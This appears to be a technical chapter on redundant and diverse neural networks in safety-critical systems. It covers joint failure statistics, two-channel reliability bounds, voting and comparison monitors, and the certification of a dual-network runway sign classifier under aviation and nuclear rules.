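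On rainy nights, the three measures do not all change in the same direction. The networks share most of their errors there, and φ rises from 0.30 overall to 0.70. But the ratio to independence falls from 31 to about 4, because networks that each fail on 18.5% of images would often fail together by chance. A developer who looked only at the ratio would wrongly conclude that the networks were less alike on rainy nights than overall.

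The last column adds up to about 7, so differences in difficulty between conditions would lead to about 7 shared errors if the networks failed independently within each condition. The other 24 or so must have causes that this split does not capture, such as worn signs or headlight glare. Splitting the images further might reveal those causes, but the groups soon become too small. Even the 7,000 dry-day images, with no shared errors, show only that the joint error rate in that condition is below about 0.04%.

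The overall rate also depends on how often each condition occurs in use. If rainy nights made up 10% of a delivery van's driving instead of 2%, the same two networks would have a joint failure rate of about 1.4%.

### Why a low joint failure rate is hard to demonstrate

The 3/n rule applies to a pair of versions as it does to a single system, so showing directly that they fail together on fewer than one demand in a billion still takes three billion failure-free tests.

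Even if A and B had shared no errors on the 10,000 images, the test would not have shown that they were independent. Independent versions would share one error on average, and would share none about 37% of the time. The developer could have claimed only that the joint error rate was below 0.03%, which is three times the rate expected under independence.

The developer might try to measure the fraction of A's failures on which B also fails, then multiply it by A's failure rate. Suppose each version fails on about one in 32,000 demands, or 3 × 10⁻⁵. To support a joint rate of 10⁻⁹, the developer has to show that B also fails on no more than about one in 32,000 of A's failures. By the 3/n rule, this takes about 95,000 failures of A, with B succeeding on all of them. Collecting that many at A's failure rate takes about three billion demands. A simulator that produces hard scenes could supply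 A's failures faster, but they would count as evidence only if they resembled the failures A would have in service.

Testing each version separately does not help measure shared failures either. If neither version fails in 95,000 demands, there are no failures to compare, so two identical networks would give the same result as two independent ones.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, found the arguments that versions are independent too weak to justify assuming it. A developer who cannot run enough tests therefore cannot rely on those arguments instead.

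Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, asked whether redundant networks could reduce the amount of labelled data needed to show that a car drives better than a person. They imitated different sensors by giving networks up to five flat views of three-dimensional digits. Different views reduced the correlation between errors more efficiently than different networks on the same view, but not enough to save as much test data as independent subsystems would.

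### A second channel that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identifies a case where a developer can multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, in the early 1990s. The plant's main protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and its probability of failure had to be no worse than one in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor.

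Nobody could plausibly claim that the main system was perfect, meaning that its design would never cause a critical failure, but someone might claim it for the secondary system. Littlewood and Rushby treat hardware breakdowns separately. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and let p_B be the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The argument has four steps:

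1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. B was either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrived, so for known values of p_A and p_B, its perfection is independent of whether A fails on that demand.

This gives

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Step 4 would not work with an ordinary failure probability for B, because a demand that is hard for A is often hard for B too. Perfection means that B never fails on any demand, so the probability that B is perfect does not depend on how hard a particular demand is.

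A program is already either perfect or imperfect, but its imperfection can still be given a probability. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain a similar probability by imagining an urn containing all the programs that a comparable team could have written by the same methods. Here, p_B would be the chance of drawing an imperfect one.

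An assessor does not know p_A or p_B exactly, and doubts about one may affect the other. If A fails in testing, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirement for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a third number, *C*, the probability of a fault common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest that 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B are plausible for a well-designed system. The total is then 10⁻⁵ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻²) = 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of *C*. British nuclear assessors have a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ on claims about common-cause faults, so the argument cannot support a figure of 10⁻⁹ unless an assessor accepts a far smaller *C*.

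Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, deal with the assessor's uncertainty differently. As Littlewood and Rushby describe the result, the assessor multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 10⁸. The assessor no longer needs *C* to allow for related beliefs about p_A and p_B, but 85% is low confidence for a safety-critical system.

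The estimate of p_B has the weakest support. Testing can show that A fails on fewer than about one demand in 10,000, but people have little experience of estimating the probability that a program is imperfect. The evidence for p_B would have to come from a simple design, formal proof and tests without a single failure. If the final tests find a failure, the claim about p_B no longer holds, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the developer must replace the whole channel.

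Even a long run of successful tests may add little confidence in perfection, because a program with a tiny failure rate would pass them too. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below some very small ε. If p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

For a reactor that makes two demands a year for 50 years, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failures in B's lifetime. But ε adds almost directly to the bound, which is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ when p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 10⁻². A developer with a stricter target therefore needs a smaller ε.

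A large network could be channel A, since A is expected to have faults in this argument. Exhaustive input testing could be strong evidence for channel B. The developer could test every input if B is the radar rule that brakes when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away, or a small network with few enough inputs.

But channel B is perfect only if it never misses a person whom the car would otherwise hit, even when its code follows its rule correctly. If the radar sometimes fails to detect a child, B is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is no better than p_A. The argument suits a reactor much better than pedestrian detection, because a simple limit on temperature or pressure may cover every dangerous situation in a reactor.

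### Comparing two outputs

A comparison monitor withholds the output when A and B disagree. Exactly one network is wrong on 69 + 69 = 138 of the 10,000 images, so the monitor withholds at least those 138 outputs. Both networks are wrong on another 31, and the monitor catches these errors only when the two wrong answers differ. For example, it passes the error if both networks read a 30 limit as 80, but withholds the output if one reads 80 and the other reads "stop".

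| | All 31 wrong answers match | 20 match | None match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs withheld | 138 | 149 | 169 |
| Wrong outputs passed | 31 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct outputs passed | 9,831 | 9,831 | 9,831 |

Network A alone gives 9,900 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones. Adding the monitor therefore removes 69 correct outputs and between 69 and 100 wrong ones.

When there are only two possible answers, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", wrong answers always match. When the output is a number, whether wrong answers match depends on the monitor's tolerance. If a sign is 20 metres away and the networks estimate 28 and 29 metres, a monitor with a two-metre tolerance accepts the estimates, although both are badly wrong. With a tighter tolerance, the monitor would catch more errors but also withhold more outputs that were good enough.

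Withholding an output is useful only if the system has a safe state, such as a railway's red signals or a reactor's shutdown. An aircraft's flight controls have no such state, and a car is somewhere in between. A car can slow down when it cannot read a sign, but braking hard on a motorway whenever two networks disagree could cause a crash.

If one action is always safer, the developer can use a one-sided rule instead of a monitor. Suppose A and B are pedestrian detectors with the same error counts. The effect of the rule depends on which kind of error the counts represent:

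| Rule | If the errors are missed pedestrians | If the errors are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either detector reports a pedestrian | 31 missed | 169 false alarms |
| Brake only if both do | 169 missed | 31 false alarms |

Sizewell B's shutdown works like the first rule. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the second channel adds false alarms of its own, so a developer has to weigh these against the failures the channel prevents.

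### Voting among three

With a third network, the system can usually give an answer when one network is wrong. Suppose network C also gets 100 images wrong and shares 31 errors with A and 31 with B, and that all three fail on 20 of the images. The number on which at least two are wrong is

31 + 31 + 31 − 2 × 20 = 53

A majority vote is therefore right on 9,947 images, more than any single network gets right. On the other 53, it gives a wrong answer if two wrong answers match and no answer if all three differ.

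If the networks had failed independently, two or more would have been wrong on only about three images. If every vote without a correct majority counts as a failure, voting removes 47 of the 100 failures, and with independent failures it would remove 97. Voting therefore achieves 47 ÷ 97, or about 48%, of the gain it would achieve with independent failures. Nogueira and colleagues, who used this measure for generated programs, report it together with the reliability of the vote because the measure can be low for excellent networks and high for poor ones.

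### Weighted votes on traffic signs

A majority vote gives every network equal influence, whereas a weighted vote gives more influence to the more accurate ones. A hard vote assigns each network's whole weight to one answer, and a soft vote divides that weight among the possible answers according to the network's confidence in each.

Gao and colleagues compared these methods on German traffic signs, using three networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They scored errors by severity. Reading a 30 limit as 80 scored ten points because it could cause a serious accident, while a minor error scored one and a harmless one zero. They weighted each network in inverse proportion to its average error score on half of the test images, which gave AlexNet a weight of 0.126, VGG16 0.301 and EfficientNetB0 0.573. They evaluated the votes on the other 6,315 images.

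If one network has more than half the total weight in a hard vote, the others can never outvote it, which defeats the purpose of voting. EfficientNetB0 has that much weight in the weighted hard vote, so the vote always gives its answer. In the second of the study's two splits of the images, the weighted hard vote and EfficientNetB0 alone both have 98.16% accuracy and 16 severe errors.

The soft vote avoids this problem. It made 11 severe errors in the first split and 14 in the second, compared with 17 and 16 for EfficientNetB0 alone. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but both favour the vote. GPT-4o, a language model, also suggested weights from the same error data. In the first split, these weights gave the most accurate vote, slightly ahead of the soft vote, but it made 13 severe errors instead of 11.

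Soft voting depends on how well calibrated each network's probabilities are. Suppose three equally weighted networks choose between a 30 and an 80 limit. Two give 30 a probability of 0.55, and the third gives 80 a probability of 0.98. The totals are 1.12 for 30 and 1.88 for 80, so one overconfident network outweighs the other two.

Gao and colleagues also attacked the networks by changing the pixels slightly to cause errors. A simple attack called FGSM, which makes the change in one step, cost the weighted soft vote only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. A stronger attack called PGD, which refined the change over ten steps, did far more damage. The table gives results for the weaker of two PGD settings:

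| | Accuracy, original images | Severe errors | Accuracy, PGD attack | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.28% | 33 | 46.90% | 539 |
| Majority vote | 97.89% | 16 | 61.74% | 338 |
| Weighted hard vote | 98.16% | 16 | 60.74% | 62 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.35% | 14 | 62.20% | 48 |

Gao and colleagues compare the group with AlexNet alone, the weakest of the three networks. The weighted hard vote is a fairer baseline because it amounts to using EfficientNetB0 alone. The soft vote was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than that baseline and avoided 14 severe errors, but it still misclassified nearly four in ten signs.

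The majority vote made five times as many severe errors as the weighted hard vote. A likely reason is that the system used AlexNet's answer whenever all three networks disagreed. Such a tie-breaking rule can greatly affect results under attack, even if it rarely matters on ordinary images.

The attack on the group was probably weaker than a real one might be. When Gao and colleagues attacked EfficientNetB0 by itself, its accuracy fell to 55.47%. The weighted hard vote gives the same answers as EfficientNetB0 but scored 60.74%, so they must have tested the two on different altered images. AlexNet's results are the same in both tests, which suggests that they tested the group on images designed to fool AlexNet rather than all three networks.

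### Handing over to a simpler fallback

Instead of voting, a system can use one main version and switch to a simpler one when a monitor detects a problem. Suppose the car uses A's answer when A and B agree, and otherwise relies on a third source, such as a stored map of speed limits. If A and B give the same wrong answer on all 31 images that both get wrong, the car relies on the third source for 138 images.

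A is right on half of the 138 images where the networks disagree. If the map is right on 90% of them, it makes 14 errors, and the total is 14 + 31 = 45, compared with 100 for A alone. If the map is right on only 40%, it makes 83 errors, and the total rises to 114. The fallback therefore has to be right on more than half of these images to improve on A alone. Its overall accuracy is a poor guide, because these images may also be unusually hard for the fallback. For example, a map may be least reliable at roadworks, where temporary signs may also confuse the networks.

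A monitor can also check the main version against a safety property instead of a second answer. Littlewood and Rushby extend their argument to this design. If F_A is the rate at which the main channel fails and p_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting those failures, then

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F_A × p_B

where *M* is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. With a p_B of 10⁻³, the monitor reduces the second term to a thousandth of F_A. For a car, the monitored property might be that it can always stop within the distance its sensors can see. That is much easier to check than whether a network has read a sign correctly.

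When the monitor detects a failure, something else must take over safely. The monitor can also raise false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻³ a relatively modest claim for detecting failures. For false alarms they ask for a much stronger claim, such as 10⁻⁶, unless the alarms would do little harm or tests show that they would be rare.

### Matching boxes before voting

A sign classifier gives one answer per image, but an object detector gives a list of labeled boxes, so a voter has to match the boxes that refer to the same object before it can count votes. Nagao and Machida group boxes that have the same label and overlap enough. They measure overlap by "intersection over union" (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and use a threshold of 0.5.

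Suppose two detectors each draw a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high around a pedestrian, one 10 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and they match. If the offset is 20 pixels instead, the IoU falls to 0.33, and the voter treats the boxes as two objects with one vote each. A rule that requires two votes would discard both, even though both detectors found the pedestrian.

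Matching is harder with several cameras. If two parallel cameras are 30 centimetres apart, a pedestrian half a metre wide is shifted by more than half their width in the second image. Without a correction for the camera's position, the IoU would be about 0.25 and the boxes would not match.

Nagao and Machida compare three voting rules. The affirmative rule keeps every object that any detector reports, the consensus rule keeps those that at least half of the detectors report, and the unanimous rule keeps those that all of them report. With two detectors, the consensus and affirmative rules are the same, because a single detector is half of the total.

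They also propose two measures that do not depend on the voting rule. Coverage is the average share of items on which at least one detector is right, and certainty is the average share on which all of them are right. Items include real objects and false detections. For networks A and B, the equivalent coverage would be 99.69% and the certainty 98.31%, since both networks are wrong on 31 images and at least one is wrong on 169. Nagao and Machida argue that the reliability of any voting rule must be between certainty and coverage.

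For the five different detectors in their driving simulator, coverage was 95.6% and certainty was 62.8%. Reaching the upper figure would take a voter that always knew which detector was right. The actual votes did much less well. Nagao and Machida scored them by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and takes account of both missed objects and false detections:

| System | Coverage | mAP, affirmative | mAP, consensus | mAP, unanimous |
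|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 80.6% | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| Three models | 93.2% | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| Four models | 95.0% | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| Five models | 95.6% | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |
| YOLOv8n with five cameras | 90.3% | 0.387 | 0.374 | 0.308 |

RetinaNet, the best single model, scored 0.588. In the table, only the four-model consensus vote scored higher, by just 0.021. Of the 35 groups of three detectors, the one with the highest coverage (94.7%) scored below RetinaNet under every rule. Adding cameras raised coverage but lowered mAP under every rule, perhaps partly because boxes from different camera positions did not line up.

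Coverage is still useful for comparing groups before choosing a rule. Across the 35 groups, its correlation with mAP was 0.72 under the affirmative rule, 0.61 under consensus and 0.41 under the unanimous rule. Nagao and Machida also suggest choosing a third detector that has low certainty when paired with each of the first two. This worked in their example, but it makes sense only for detectors of similar accuracy, because a detector that was always wrong would have the lowest certainty and add no coverage.

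Neither coverage nor mAP distinguishes a missed pedestrian in front of the car from a missed vehicle in the distance. A developer would need to weight errors by severity, as Gao and colleagues did for signs, and test the chosen rule on real roads as well as in a simulator.

### Faults in the voter and the monitor

Every output passes through the voter, so a fault there can defeat all the versions at once:

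P(system fails) ≤ P(voter fails) + P(the versions' outputs lead a working voter to fail)

If the voter fails on one demand in 10,000, improving the networks cannot lower the bound on the system's failure rate below that. The voter therefore has to meet the reliability target of the whole system.

A simple voter can be easy to verify. If each of three networks returns one of 43 signs or no answer, a majority voter without memory has 44³ = 85,184 possible inputs, and a computer can test them all in less than a second. A weighted soft vote takes 129 probabilities, which have far too many possible combinations to test exhaustively. A voter for object detection receives varying-length lists of boxes, so its developer has to verify the code that matches the boxes by ordinary methods. A more sophisticated vote may make fewer errors on test images but be harder to trust.

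The voter also has to check that all the outputs refer to the same camera frame, since some may arrive late, and it needs a rule for when one does not arrive. A car at 30 metres per second travels three metres in a tenth of a second, so outputs from frames that far apart in time describe different scenes.

A system that chooses between channels can fail even if the selected channel is calculating correctly. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 while other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled fuel transfer, and the one judged "healthiest" sent the commands. That computer had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning system was designed to ignore its signal unless both computers had failed.

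Software that prepares the data for the channels can also be a single point of failure. Littlewood and Rushby attribute a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor method of removing spikes from sensor data, in software that had no dissimilar backup.

A monitor can also work as specified and still make a situation worse. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong design for that system, because implausible data was a poor sign of the fault the monitor was meant to detect.

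## What regulators give credit for

Aviation rules allow a developer to build each of two independent components to a lower design assurance level than the whole system, and so do less work on each, if both would have to fail before anything dangerous happened. It is not settled whether two dissimilar neural networks can qualify.

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) combine two networks developed to Level D with a comparison monitor, and argue that the whole system can reach Level C. This is a research study, and no regulator has approved the system.

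### The runway sign classifier

The classifier finds airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. In its simplest use, it gives the pilot the content of the signs, which requires Level D. In the 2023 study, it warns the crew or applies the brakes if the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission, which requires Level C. A third use, guiding an aircraft that taxis by itself, would require Level B or A.

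The Level D system had one network, a YOLOv2 detector. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel trained and tested it on 500 images from the FlightGear simulator and about 50 frames from videos of taxiing aircraft. They were still evaluating whether dissimilar networks could justify a reduction from Level C to Level D. Their 2022 paper, *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, then proposed a workflow that combines dissimilar networks with extra checks on the data. The runway sign study applies this workflow by adding a second detector, Faster R-CNN.

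The study sets six requirements for making the two networks dissimilar:

| What must differ | What the team did | What may still be shared |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A one-stage detector with a 19-layer backbone and a two-stage detector with a 50-layer backbone | The images used to pretrain the backbones |
| Datasets | FlightGear images for one network, X-Plane simulator images for the other | The list of conditions to simulate |
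| Programming language | MATLAB and Python | The libraries that do the arithmetic |
| Hardware | Not built | Everything, until someone builds it |
| Developers | Different people | The project and its requirements |
| Verifiers | Not reported | Possibly the same people |

The networks differ in architecture and data, but a reviewer would also have to check what they have in common. Ready-made versions of both backbones are usually pretrained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, and the study does not say whether the team used them. On a computer with an Nvidia graphics card, MATLAB and Python also normally pass the network's calculations to the same Nvidia library.

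The two simulators render the same world differently, so a flaw in one simulator's graphics should affect only one network. But both datasets must cover the same list of conditions: three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day (dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk), and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. The list omits night, so neither dataset has to include images taken then.

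The list also calls only for signs 10 to 16 metres away, although the system requirements, which the team kept from the Level D study, are for the classifier to recognise signs up to 75 metres away. If an aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second first reads a sign at 16 metres, starts braking half a second later and slows by 3 metres per second every second, it stops about 6 metres past the sign. The aircraft is hypothetical, so the team chose the numbers in the original requirements arbitrarily, but a real project with this mismatch could train two excellent networks that both read the sign too late.

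### The overlap threshold

The monitor compares the two networks' sign classes and boxes. If the classes match and the boxes overlap enough, it forwards YOLOv2's answer. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), with a threshold of 0.32.

Dmitriev and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.32 so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. They measured the overlaps on the FlightGear test images and found an average of 0.66. They then fitted a Beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 5.88 and 3.01. On that curve, only about 1.8% of pairs overlap by less than 0.32. A threshold of about 0.39 would have withheld 5% of outputs. The lower threshold leaves some room for outputs lost in other ways, such as when the networks disagree about the class.

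An IoU of 0.32 is a loose match. Two boxes that are each 50 pixels wide can be offset by 25 pixels and still pass, with an IoU of 0.33. Accepting such a loose match has some justification, because the Level D study counted a detection as correct if its overlap with the true box was greater than 50%, and two boxes that err in opposite directions can both meet that standard while having an IoU of only about 0.2 with each other. But the monitor also accepts a pair in which Faster R-CNN's box is exactly right and YOLOv2's is off by half the width of the sign, and it then outputs YOLOv2's box.

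The threshold also comes from one simulator's images. YOLOv2 was trained on FlightGear images and Faster R-CNN was not, so the overlaps could be quite different on X-Plane or real images. The study does not report how the pair performed on either. If the models' boxes overlapped less on real images, the monitor would withhold more than 5% of outputs, and a developer who then lowered the threshold to restore availability would let more errors through.

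Comparing classes may catch few errors. In the Level D study, the network distinguished only mandatory signs, which have a red background, from information signs, which have a yellow one, and ordinary character-recognition software then read the text. If the new system keeps those two classes, its two networks will agree whenever both get the class wrong, so the comparison will miss the error. The new monitor compares only boxes and classes, so it also would not detect a runway number misread by the character-recognition software.

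### How two Level D parts can make a Level C system

The study's claim depends on a rule in ARP4754A, SAE International's 2010 guide to developing aircraft systems. Engineers first work out which components would have to fail together to cause each dangerous event. If the event requires several independent components to fail, the developer can choose between two ways of assigning levels:

| Worst effect of the event | One component carries the full level | Two components share the burden |
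|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (A) | One at A, others at least C | Two at B, others at least C |
| Hazardous (B) | One at B, others at least D | Two at C, others at least D |
| Major (C) | One at C, others at the level their own failures call for | Two at D, others at the level their own failures call for |

Two independent Level D networks can therefore support a Level C function, but adding more Level D networks cannot extend this to a Level B function. The developer could not raise both networks to Level C either, because Dmitriev and colleagues regard the traceability objectives that start at that level as unachievable for a learned model. A Level D network could still be part of a Level B system if a conventional channel met Level B on its own.

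ARP4754A separates two kinds of independence. Two components have functional independence if they do different things under different requirements, as wheel brakes and thrust reversers do when they slow an aircraft. They have item development independence if they do the same thing but have different designs. The two sign detectors qualify only for item development independence, because both look for signs in the same images. A mistake in their shared requirements would affect both, so the work on those requirements has to stay at Level C. The work on the camera, the image processing and the monitor also has to stay at Level C.

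DO-178C, which applies after the system engineers have assigned the levels, is more cautious. It says that dissimilar versions may avoid some shared errors, but that developers usually cannot measure how dissimilar two versions are. It therefore treats a second version mainly as extra protection, added after the software has met the verification objectives for its level. To verify each version less thoroughly, a developer has to show that the reduced work still meets the objectives and finds errors equally well in each version.

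The two documents are compatible. Under ARP4754A, independence can lower the level of each version, and DO-178C then requires full evidence for each version at that lower level. A developer should not expect to use the same dissimilarity both to lower the level and to skip objectives at that level.

### The compliance count

Dmitriev and colleagues address 23 objectives that apply at Level C but not at Level D, most from DO-178C and three from its supplement on model-based development. They report meeting 14 directly, covering four by testing the networks instead of the compiled code, and justifying five by the architecture.

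Their own list supports only four in that last group. The fifth concerns data and control coupling, which is how the parts of a program pass data to one another and trigger one another. They say that ordinary methods can deal with it, but they left it out of the study. Sorting the 23 objectives by the evidence behind them gives a clearer picture:

| Evidence | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Peer review | 7 |
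| Tests of the networks | 5 |
| A check that the test data cover the requirements | 1 |
| The trained network counts as the software design | 1 |
| Work on the networks in place of work on the compiled code | 4 |
| The second network and the monitor | 4 |
| None, since the study left it out | 1 |

Of the 14 objectives that were met directly, half depend on peer review. Reviewing written requirements or test procedures is ordinary practice, but in two cases people reviewed the trained networks themselves to check that the design followed the project's standards. They could check how the layers were arranged, but could hardly check the millions of weights.

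A network cannot by itself meet the four objectives that rely on the second network. One requires the developer to identify low-level requirements that come from no higher-level requirement, and another requires a trace between the two levels. The other two concern test coverage of the low-level requirements and of the code. Dmitriev and colleagues found no counterpart to any of the four in EASA's 2023 guidance on machine learning. An applicant who followed that guidance would therefore not need a second network for these objectives, though there might be other good reasons to have one.

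The count also can't show that Level D is the right level for the networks, because that depends on whether they are independent. If they are, the Level C objectives don't apply to them and the four gaps don't matter. Otherwise, the second network can't justify the gaps. Meeting the other objectives is useful evidence about each network, but it is no evidence that the two fail on different images.

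### The monitor makes missed signs more likely

The Level C system is meant to stop an aircraft from passing a holding-position sign without permission, so its most dangerous failure is probably a missed sign. The monitor forwards a sign only if both networks report it, so a miss by either network suppresses the warning.

A wrong output and a missing output are separate failure conditions in a safety assessment. Both networks have to fail before a wrong sign gets past the monitor, so it may be reasonable to reduce each to Level D for that failure. But a failure in either network is enough to cause a missing warning, so each needs the level required for that failure.

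The argument for Level D therefore works only if a missing warning is a minor failure. It might be, if the crew is still watching for signs and the cockpit clearly shows when the output is invalid. But when both networks miss a sign, the cockpit has no disagreement to show. DO-178C similarly cautions about dissimilar software in general, because a monitor that withholds outputs makes loss of the function more likely.

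The 95% availability target also allows the system to withhold many warnings. If it withheld 5% of signs at random, an aircraft that passed ten signs would have a 40% chance of missing at least one. Checking each sign in several frames would help, but neighbouring frames are not independent tests.

A developer could instead use a rule that warns the crew when either network reports a holding-position sign, though this would produce more false warnings. The rule for automatic braking might need to be stricter, because a false alarm would stop the aircraft on a taxiway.

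### Nobody counted the joint errors

Dmitriev and colleagues report an average precision of 100% for Faster R-CNN on its test images. The Level D study reports more than 99% for YOLOv2 on synthetic and real images combined. Neither study reports how many images both networks got wrong, which is the most important figure for arguing that they are independent.

The overlap between the two networks' boxes does not show whether the networks make the same errors. If both draw a box around the same advertising board and classify it as a sign, the overlap is high even though both are wrong. The shape of the overlap distribution shows only how much the boxes vary, although the team sees it as consistent with dissimilar designs.

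The Level D study's test set was probably too small to find joint errors. It held 150 images, 30% of the study's 500 simulator images. If the team reused those images to test the pair and found no joint failures, the 3/n rule would support a claim that the pair fails together on fewer than 2% of images. Two networks that were each right on 99% of images would make only one or two errors each to compare.

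Those images had also influenced the design. In the Level D study, Dmitriev and colleagues tested the network, examined its failures, corrected or added training data, and repeated the process until the network reached the target. They later trained it further on the real frames. This is a sensible way to improve a prototype, but the final test of a certified system needs images that were not used in its development.

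The Level D study's use of "precision" is also misleading. It divided correct detections by the number of signs in the images, which most engineers would call recall. A false detection in a normal image does not lower that figure, so a network could score 99% and still report signs that are not there.

Both networks also depend on the same camera, so a drop of water on the lens can hide a sign from both. The study leaves the camera and image processing to ordinary assurance methods, which can find design faults in them but cannot provide a second view.

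### Where aviation rules for learned models stand

Aviation still has no finished standard for learned models. SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one, which will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their August 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. At the time, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot.

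The standard missed that date. EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed it as under development, and the committee's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to publish worked use cases and supporting information in June 2027, so early applicants may have to use the standard without them.

The first edition will cover only models that finish learning from labelled data before installation, and only up to Level C. The 2025 presentation does not mention dissimilar models. It excludes results above Level C, but it is unclear whether this limit applies to the whole function or to each component, so a Level B system built from two Level C components might not be covered. An applicant who plans to use the standard this way should settle the question with the regulator first.

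EASA's position is the most direct obstacle to the runway sign argument. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of European and American practice by the industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that EASA will not at first accept learned components at Level A or B, nor will it lower a learned component's level just because the component is part of a larger system. If EASA applies this to redundant networks, both sign detectors would have to meet Level C and the main saving would disappear. A second network could still be useful as added protection, since EASA expects extra safety measures where people cannot fully explain how a model works.

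EASA's rules are also unfinished. Its first proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes it as a general framework, with a second proposal due in 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for those areas.

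EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a third issue of its technical guidance, which extends the guidance to more automated systems and to reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. EASA (2026) still called it a proposed issue in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities.

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Collins Aerospace, where one of the three engineers works, proposed a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot, a Level D function. The FAA agreed in writing on how the company could show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA gave the network no relief for being only one part of the software, so its practice in this case resembles EASA's rule.

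The FAA has also told industry what it wants to know about a trained model:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended conditions
- how large its errors are likely to be in use
- how much statistical confidence the developer has in its outputs
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

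All six describe one model at a time, so a developer seeking credit for a pair would also have to propose a measure of joint failure. The FAA is also concerned that ED-324 concentrates on the development process and gives too little attention to the finished model. The runway sign study has a similar weakness, because it documents seven peer reviews but no joint error count.

The FAA published two research reports in mid-2026 that explore other approaches. The June report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, comes from a project that ended in September 2024. It examines run-time assurance (using a monitor and a trusted fallback during operation) and contingency management (planning what the aircraft does when something goes wrong). It recommends new standards written specifically for AI.

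The more ambitious July report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), builds a safety argument for a Level A system using "overarching properties", an alternative to the long list of objectives in DO-178C. The developer has to show that the defined behaviour is what people need, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. The report gives examples of requirements that limit the risk from an unpredictable network. According to the report, the approach needs further work to become robust and practical. The runway system is an example for testing the argument, so "DAL A" in the title does not mean the system has been approved.

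### Diversity in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have more experience giving credit for diversity. The NRC accepts either sufficient diversity or complete testing as grounds for excluding a common-cause failure from further consideration. A plant can also use a diverse backup of lower formal quality than the main protection system if the backup is good enough for the job, but this does not lower the standard for the main system. The aviation rule is more generous because it can lower the level of both versions.

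A 1994 guide written for the NRC, known as NUREG/CR-6303, divides diversity into six kinds. Applying them to the runway sign classifier shows where its two networks differ and where they don't:

| Kind of diversity | Meaning | Runway sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different approaches to the same problem | Partly, with one-stage and two-stage detectors |
| Equipment | Different hardware | Required but not built |
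| Functional | Different physical actions with the same safety purpose | None |
| Human | Different people | Different developers |
| Signal | Different measured quantities | None, since both use one camera |
| Software | Different programs by different groups | Different networks and software tools |

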